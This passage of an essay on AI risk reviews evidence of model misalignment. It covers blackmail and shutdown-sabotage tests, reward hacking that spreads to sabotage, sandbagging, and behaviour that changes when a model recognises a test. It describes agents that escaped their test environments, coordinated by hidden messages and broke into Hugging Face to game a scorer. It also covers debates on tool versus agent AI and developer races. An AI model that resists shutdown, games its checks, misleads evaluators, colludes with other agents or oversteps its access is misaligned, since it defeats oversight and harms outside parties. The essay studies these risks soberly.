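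Small changes to the instructions have large effects. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran the affair scenario with GPT-4.1 and found a blackmail rate of 65 percent, which fell to 11 percent when the instructions gave the model the role of a "principal". A drive for self-preservation that weakens this much when the model is given a different role isn't very deep. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), newer models refused both to blackmail the executive and to pass secrets to a competitor, although a length limit cut off some of the refusals. By then the scenarios had been public for about a year. The developers may have fixed the behaviour, or the models may have learned to recognise the scenarios, and the paper recommends harder and less public tests.

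Evidence that models resist being switched off has weakened in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow it. Other researchers traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task. But instrumental convergence predicts that a machine will block its own shutdown to finish a task, even if it has no fear of death.

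### Learning to cheat

Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic scorer rewards success. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model might make a program exit early so that the tests report no failures.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on its training tasks. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks would work. When the model began to cheat regularly, its behaviour also became worse on tests unrelated to coding tricks. It tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs when asked to help with a research project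 on detecting cheating. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half its answers about how to hide them.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary training as a polite assistant. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations that resembled this training, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Good behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act when it uses tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. As with the insecure code, the effect seems to depend on what the behaviour implies about the character of whoever does it.

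In August 2026 Anthropic reported a version of the experiment that used flawed tasks from its own training and, as far as is known, no added documents about cheating. The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *Anthropic Strengthens Safety Measures After Claude "Deviation" Cases* (2026), reports that the company reviewed its training tasks that spring and found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10 percent of them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its test environment, attacked internal and outside systems, and altered its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did this to a similar degree. The comparison is good evidence that the training caused the behavior. It also means that a developer can produce such a model by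 being careless about its training tasks.

### Training against covert behaviour

OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, which *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) defines as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In one test, a model answering chemistry questions comes across a document saying that models scoring above 50 percent will not be deployed. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reasoned that it should get some questions wrong on purpose.

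The researchers taught models a short set of written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. In a wide range of tests unlike those used in training, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of runs for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini. These roughly thirtyfold reductions did not require a complete written account of human values.

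But the models often noted in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they did so more often after the training. When the researchers edited this reasoning, covert behaviour became rarer if the models thought they were in a test and more common if they didn't, so part of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests. This could matter a lot for a model with Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates, which were 6.5 percent in cases it took for tests and 55.1 percent in those it took for real. If the model recognised nine tests out of ten, its developer would measure a rate of about 11 percent, a fifth of the rate in real use.

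### Audits and risk ratings

In ordinary use, today's models mostly do what people ask, and their developers' tests suggest that some are improving. Anthropic runs an automated audit that puts each model through thousands of simulated situations, now including impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far and was much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. Despite these scores, when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

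Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" earlier in the year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in late July, still rated it "very low". The company raised the rating in August, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

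The "low" rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on an argument rather than a measurement. The argument is roughly that the models probably can't do much in secret, and that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about would do little harm. Severe and general misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely, partly because earlier models turned out not to have it, and monitoring would probably catch the rest. The report also lists ways in which this could be wrong, including that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic did find misbehaviour. In one test, several copies of Claude shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5 "Stops at Nothing"* (2026). The model also misled evaluators about the quality of its work.

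Outsiders have had limited means of checking the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They relied only on the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about an earlier model, that some reassuring conclusions rest on tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. That complaint seems to apply to the ratings in general. They are reasonable judgements about near-term catastrophe but much weaker evidence of which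 goals the models have.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in these tests got out of their isolated environments and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' motives on behalf of METR and the safety research group Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Below, "believed" and "wanted" are shorthand for what an agent wrote there and what it then did.

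OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They could already produce the expected answers, but they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had found its answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

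The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 percent soon took part. They reasoned that it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help one another. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that, although the recruiters tended to pick agents with little left to lose.

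OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. Some agents also began to collect passwords and access unrelated to their own task because these might be useful to the group later, though nobody had given any of them the goal of gaining power. This is the clearest case so far of instrumental convergence outside a thought experiment.

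Some other agents read the messages, called the activity unethical and left, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission and carried on.

The investigation did not establish the deeper causes. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the model mainly responsible. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR says outsiders would need to run the models themselves and search the training data to answer such questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that the most thorough inquiries would remove parts of the training data to see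 whether the behaviour goes away.

Anthropic had incidents of its own that look more like mistakes. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to the wrong setting "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", as quoted in Mowshowitz's post. But ITmedia reports that Anthropic's own early analysis found that the models had explained away signs that the targets were real and had been reckless about possible harm. If the models dismissed those signs because accepting them would have interfered with their task, the incidents were only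 partly mistakes.

### Is over-eagerness a harmful goal?

OpenAI saw the same tendency again in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within what it was authorised to do and in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It would continue a task without asking and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done. Jain said that it was hard to find the right balance between avoiding laziness and staying within authorised limits (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

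All this is arguably an engineering fault. The agents at Hugging Face weren't trying to hurt anyone, and in the cases the investigators saw, they falsified records to fool a scoring program rather than a person. OpenAI had left out the safeguards that its customers' agents run with. In later tests, using the ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A deep goal shouldn't depend so heavily on the wording of the instructions. OpenAI is also training its models to recognise a broken task and stop, which is an ordinary repair.

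But a goal can be non-trivially bad without malice, as with the broom that floods the workshop. The goal of getting a task marked as passed, by whatever means, did little damage while the models were weak. OpenAI compares the incident to a boat-racing program from about ten years ago that learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. That program and the agents of 2026 had much the same fault, but only the agents could break into another company. The agents had also noticed that what they were doing was wrong, so better information would not have stopped them.

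Over-eagerness of this kind is therefore a harmful goal, though a shallow one that appears only in some circumstances. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary training avoids harmful goals by itself, but it doesn't refute the claim that developers can avoid them. Some remedies have worked so far, such as fixing the flawed tasks and rewarding models for stopping, and they didn't involve anything close to a complete account of human values. In the same month that OpenAI gave up on GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its limits, Anthropic released a model that overstepped its limits less than its predecessors did.

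The hundredfold improvement is less comforting when agents can recruit each other. If one agent in 1,000 would start an attack under test conditions and one in 100,000 in normal use, a company running a million agents would still have about ten that started one. In July a single agent set up the message board that the attackers mainly used, and most of the agents that joined later only had to go along with the others.

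### From today's models to more capable ones

Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 5.5 is still far from being able to replace the company's research staff. A smarter-than-human system would be a different kind of machine, and its makers would want to know how far the good behaviour of today's models carries over to it.

Experience with one model carries over best to its immediate successor, because the two are similar. If developers fix the faults they find before taking the next small step, they may never face a large and sudden change. This is the strongest argument from experience, and Anthropic relies on it in its risk report. But Anthropic concedes in the same report that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Faults also don't always shrink from one model to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was worse than its predecessor.

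A long record of good behaviour also counts for less if the models rarely had the chance to behave badly. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal work. It found the four break-ins, or one per 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as severe. Its first search had covered only the roughly 141,000 cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Three of those contained a break-in, or one in 47,000. This second rate is more than 2,500 times as high, and it is more relevant to a future system that will always have such access. More capable systems will also find opportunities that today's models miss, as the smile-seeking machine did in Yudkowsky's example.

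Finally, people can only train away bad behaviour that they recognise, and recognising it is already difficult. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled the first security alarm in July didn't know what it meant. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

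## Do limited AIs stay limited once they are useful?

The third claim behind limited AI is that developers can build a limited system before general intelligence arrives and that it will stay limited. But if an AI saves people time, they have a reason to lift its limits. Whenever an AI works faster than the people who check it, developers have to decide how much to leave to it, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did.

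### Why tools become agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that an AI that only gives advice will lose out to one that acts, because the agent earns more and learns better.

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a job helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the work and one for a person to check it. Dropping the check would save 10 percent of the time. If an AI then cuts the nine hours to six minutes, the whole job takes 1.1 hours, and dropping the check would save 91 percent. So the better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

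The person may also stop being much help. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

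The other half of the argument is that a learner able to act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to within a degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a compound breaks down. She needs roughly 1,000 tests if somebody else picks the temperatures at random, but only ten if she picks them herself, starting at 500 and halving the remaining range each time. Karnofsky's Google Maps AGI had a fixed set of data, so it would have learned the slow way. Gwern's own example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It reached professional level by predicting the moves in records of human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself and trying positions that the records didn't contain.

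*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool could recommend being given more control without having any desire for power. Suppose a hospital asks a planning program for the best way to cut waiting times with the resources it already has. The program is one of those resources, and it may manage bookings better than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could be to let it run them. A tool that accurately reports its results would display that plan. If the manager reads it, finds nothing wrong with it and approves it, the program becomes an agent even though Karnofsky's safeguard has worked as he intended.

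### How far the argument goes

Gwern gives a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can match any tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. He adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The agents at Hugging Face had not learned when to stop, and their mistakes did serious harm to someone else.

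Accidents can also reverse the economic argument for agents. Suppose a tool earns a company $1 million a year and an unchecked agent earns $2 million, but the agent has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year, which equals the agent's earnings, so the company should keep the tool. But if outsiders bear nine-tenths of the damage, the company's expected loss is only $200,000, and the agent is worth $800,000 a year more to it than the tool. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

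His argument about learning proves less than it seems to, because he uses "action" very broadly. Many of his examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely or which examples to train on next. An AI can make these choices without any power over the outside world, just as AlphaGo learned by acting only on a Go board.

Language models complicate the matter because they acquired most of their knowledge passively, by predicting a fixed body of text. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He also noticed that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, was already good at playing the part of an agent. Passive learning thus produced systems that knew a great deal and needed fairly little extra training to act on that knowledge.

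### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can have everything a general agent would offer without building one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Each service does a bounded job with bounded resources in a bounded time. Many services together, including the service of developing new ones, could eventually cover every task people want done.

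Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. One AI service works out what the staff need and asks about anything unclear. Another proposes designs, a third builds and tests the most promising one, and a fourth monitors it in use. Other services check their work for faults. None of these services needs a goal that lasts beyond its own task.

Drexler's example of a safe but extremely capable service is translation. A superhuman translator might know a great deal of physics and psychology, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. If its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, training penalises any computing it uses to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Stronger optimisation here keeps the system closer to its task, whereas in most of Yudkowsky's examples it leads a machine to do something other than what people wanted.

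The same reasoning applies to AI that improves AI. If AI can take over human tasks one by one, it can take over the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and testing training methods, none of which requires competence at everything. Progress could therefore become very fast without any single program rewriting itself, and each released product could stay fixed while in use. Drexler concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value", because the services could already do whatever such an agent would do.

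He expects competition to push people into handing over tactical decisions, where speed matters, as in markets and battles. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, because there is more time, the stakes are higher and people can judge the advice they get.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with part of this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he saw a dilemma for Drexler, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

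Ngo thinks the combination would be uncompetitive for several reasons. Many tasks are hard to split between services. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how one service would pass such an impression to another. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once. Someone or something also has to coordinate the services on new problems, and a coordinator that plans over long periods and understands the world broadly begins to resemble the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

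His example of how people stop being involved in decisions is a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it. The company then has no reason to employ her, and the combined system may end up with an order to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler also concedes in his report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it.

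Events since 2019 have favoured Drexler on how companies use AI and Ngo on how they build it. Companies run millions of copies of their models in separate roles, and a released model usually stays fixed while it works. But the models aren't narrow, because adapting one general model to many tasks can be cheaper than building a model for each. Suppose a separate model for each task costs $10 million, while a general model costs $500 million plus $1 million to adapt it to each task. The general model is cheaper for 56 or more tasks, and each further task costs a tenth as much. The limits on a modern AI service are therefore mostly in its instructions and permissions. Its owner can lift those in an afternoon, whereas a program that can only translate would need rebuilding to do anything else.

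The break-in at Hugging Face also showed how agents with bounded jobs can together do something outside those jobs. Each agent had its own test to complete, and the attack arose from the messages between them. Drexler had listed agent-like behaviour arising from interactions among services as a risk that needed more study. He thought using diverse systems could prevent collusion, but OpenAI was running many copies of a few models.

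### The predictions of 2011 to 2013

Karnofsky told Tallinn in June 2011 that software would keep working as a tool until people connected it to something that acts. He thought they wouldn't do this "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so".

The first chatbots based on large language models fitted his picture well. They displayed text, and the user decided what to do with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) records how its engineers moved away from this arrangement. The lines of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Some of this increase must be due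 to better models, but the timing is what we would expect from Gwern's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation for the industry as a whole: customers want agents, and selling them makes business sense.

The developers were not very confident that this was safe. Anthropic kept releasing agents after raising its own estimate of the risk, and OpenAI's agents escaped environments that the company had expected to contain them. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind, but by then the company had given many earlier models the means to act. Developers therefore seem to require some confidence before they let a model act, and to find out afterwards whether it was enough.

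Tallinn's predictions were more accurate. He expected developers to use an early AI to program its successor, much as engineers use a compiler to compile its next version. He also expected rival groups to cut the time their AIs spent waiting for a person. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. One of its engineers had not written a line of code in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

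Karnofsky had replied that developers would use a budding AGI only in clearly safe ways, such as asking it to suggest improvements and then considering them. People at Anthropic still review Claude's code, but The Decoder reports that this review has become the company's new bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, a check is most tempting to drop when it is the bottleneck, because that is when dropping it would speed up the work most.

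The correspondence that Karnofsky and Tallinn published and the 2013 meeting contain other forecasts that can now be compared with events.

| Forecast | Record by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky: people will connect AI to actions only when very confident of its safety | Mostly wrong |
| Karnofsky: AGI will probably come from working out how the brain predicts and running that method on better hardware | Wrong so far; engineers trained large networks without first understanding the brain |
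| Karnofsky: many revolutionary narrow AIs will come before AGI | Right, though general models now attract more attention |
| Karnofsky: people will work alongside AI on its successors, and no AI will rewrite itself alone from a low level | Right so far |
| Tallinn: developers will use early versions to program later ones | Right |
| Tallinn: at least a 10 percent chance of AGI within two decades | Open until 2031 |
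| Yudkowsky: an oracle without goals may take 50 years longer than a Friendly AI | Doubtful; broad predictors exist and a Friendly AI does not |

The record suggests that Karnofsky understood the technology's early form better than Yudkowsky did, while Tallinn understood better what people would do with it.

### How much of AI research has AI taken over?

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure than its share of code. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

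All these figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, since it was preparing to go public when it released the figures on code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The company admits that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026) notes. It wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

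Eight times as much code and less than twice as much research may sound contradictory, but Amdahl's law allows both. If writing code took a fraction *f* of a researcher's time and AI makes that part *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *f* at one half and *s* at eight, the speedup is about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2. To go much faster, Anthropic would have to hand Claude the other half of the work too, including choosing experiments and judging the results. The rise in work that Claude leads suggests that Anthropic has begun to do this.

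### Is the period before general intelligence still open?

METR measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It gave no more precise figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

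Anthropic said in June that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach 170 hours, or a month of a person's working time, in about 14 months. But an agent still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. An agent with a long horizon on METR's tasks may therefore still need a lot of supervision.

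ARC-AGI-3 instead puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 percent. In September the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games. It scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

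The harness accounts for the gap of 37 percentage points between the two scores, so a developer who wants to keep an AI limited may measure its abilities with one set of software and badly underestimate what a customer can do with another.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they define AGI differently. In July, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for AI that passes a harder list, which includes assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens before 2100, its median expert said 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) said 2047. The institute warned that recent benchmark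 results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. At the early end, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

AGI, as usually defined, probably hasn't arrived yet. Today's agents need supervision on long projects, and Anthropic judges that its models can't yet replace its research staff. But anyone who wants to use limited AI to prepare for AGI should plan on having a few years rather than the decades that Karnofsky's argument allowed for.

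### Systems that stayed narrow

Some limited AIs have stayed limited. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its second version, presented in 2020, was much more accurate than the first. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It supports the second claim, that a limited AI can be useful enough to matter, and nobody has had a reason to turn it into a general agent.

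Gwern's two pressures are weak for AlphaFold. It gives a biologist the structure she wants directly, so removing her from the loop would save little. It also had good data to learn from without running experiments itself, because laboratories had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment and storing them in a public database. Most scientific problems lack such a database, and for those, an AI that chooses its own experiments has the same advantage as the chemist who needs ten tests instead of 1,000.

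Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues for imposing this kind of restriction deliberately. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and says the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow developers to build systems with one or two of these properties, with stricter safety requirements for more powerful combinations, but not systems with all three. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at one task but has little autonomy or generality. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but not autonomous. A coding agent that works alone for hours is already close to having all three.

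His scheme allows a lot of useful AI and doesn't require anybody to define human values. But some of the properties are easier to add than others. To make a chatbot autonomous, someone only has to write a loop that carries out its answers and feeds it the results, as in Tallinn's master program. The same loop around AlphaFold would only produce more protein structures. A limit on generality is therefore much harder to get around than a limit on autonomy, but the largest models are profitable because they are general.

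People can also misuse narrow AIs. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous is as useful to a poisoner as to a drug company. A general agent can also run narrow programs. With access to AlphaFold, it can predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold does, even if AlphaFold itself is carefully limited.

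## What if a less careful developer builds a smarter-than-human system first?

One company's limits on its own AI do not bind other developers. The argument that a less careful developer will build a smarter-than-human system first begins with precautions, which take time or make a product less capable, so a developer who skips them gets ahead. Knowledge also spreads and computing gets cheaper, so more groups can build what only the leaders could before. When many groups can try, one of them will probably be careless even if most are not. A smarter-than-human system with harmful goals may be able to overpower everyone else, so a single failure could be disastrous however careful the other developers were.

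### The argument in the early exchanges

Karnofsky accepted much of this in 2011, in emails that he and Tallinn published. Tallinn had asked him to imagine several groups that each owned a Google Maps AGI, and suggested that they would try to sabotage one another's machines. Karnofsky agreed, but thought the contest would end too quickly for sabotage to matter. He wrote that the "first reckless and unethical person to turn theirs on probably wins", because that person could use the machine to develop superweapons, take control of the world and stop every other project. He thought a week's head start would be plenty.

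He was describing a person who misuses an obedient machine, whereas Tallinn and Yudkowsky were more worried about a machine with harmful goals of its own. But he had granted that one reckless owner could be enough, because the machine might arrive suddenly, just as computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight once engineers knew how to program it.

At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky wanted to leave the hardest problems of Friendly AI until researchers had better AI tools to help with them. In the list of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published afterwards, Yudkowsky replied that development might be faster and harder to control than we would like, so there might be no time left to use those tools. He also couldn't picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier.

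In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Muehlhauser gives a reason to expect an unsafe system first. He says the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI programs, which is very different from a system designed for safety from the start. He also worried that safety research could help careless teams. If most of the work on a Friendly AI is building an AI to an unusually high standard, such a team could use the published results to build an AGI.

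### Three ways for the unsafe system to come first

*Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI*, an essay by John Maxwell, describes several ways this could happen. Maxwell calls a superintelligent system friendly if it does a good job of helping people. That includes a safe genie, so his stories apply to limited AIs as well.

In the "roadblock" story, a safe system requires everything an unsafe one does plus a further discovery. A careful team can see that its machine has the wrong goals but can't work out in a reasonable time how to fix them. Maxwell warns that listing the failures of existing systems doesn't prove that such a roadblock exists, because the discoveries that make AGI possible might also fix those failures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that AI safety should be part of ordinary AI research, just as making sure bridges stay up is part of civil engineering.

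In the "security" story, nobody notices the flaw. Many websites have had a fault that lets attackers run commands by typing them into a box meant for a name or address. Once programmers know about the fault, they can usually fix it easily, and the fix may change only a few lines.

In the "alchemy" story, engineers use techniques without knowing why they work. Maxwell's example is batch normalisation, a common method of speeding up the training of neural networks, which two researchers said in a 2017 talk that the whole field relied on and hardly understood. Just as chemistry came after alchemy, the understanding needed for a safe AGI might come after the AGI. Yudkowsky had told the 2013 meeting that AI researchers find algorithms that work, then try to make them transparent, and use them anyway if this proves too hard. Companies later built large language models in much this way. Maxwell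 adds that an AGI made of unreliable parts may not work well enough to be a threat, at least until it can improve the parts.

If most safety problems are like the website fault, careful developers can help everyone by publishing what they find, because even a careless developer has no reason to refuse a free fix that takes an afternoon. But if safety requires a discovery that adds a year to every project, publishing it will not persuade a developer in a hurry to use it.

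### Ten developers over ten years

Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of building a smarter-than-human system that is unsafe. The figure is only for illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* developers does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*),

where *p* is the yearly chance for each. For ten developers over ten years, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. If nine of them stop completely, it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent.

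So if nine developers out of ten show restraint, most of the risk in this example disappears, but the remaining chance of disaster is still higher than anyone would accept from an airline or a power station. Independence here means that one developer's failure is no evidence about whether the others will fail. That is unlikely to be true of companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the developers' average risk still at 2 percent per year.

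| Assumption | Ten-year risk with all ten active | Ten-year risk after nine stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% chance per year | 87% | 18% |
| In any year, either all ten fail or none does | 18% | 18% |
| Even odds that the yearly chance is 4% for everyone or zero for everyone | 49% | 17% |
| Nine careful developers at 1% and a careless one at 11%; the careful ones stop | 87% | 69% |

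If the developers share flaws, the danger is lower than in the simple calculation, and restraint reduces it less. The bottom row is the most troubling for anyone who hopes voluntary caution will solve the problem, because the developers most willing to stop are probably those whose systems were least dangerous to begin with.

The remaining developer's own risk could rise if it picks up the customers and staff of the nine that stopped. At 5 percent per year, the ten-year risk would be 40 percent instead of 18.

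### Why careful teams cut corners

A developer can take fewer precautions without being reckless by nature. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race in which every team understands the danger and weighs it correctly.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own.

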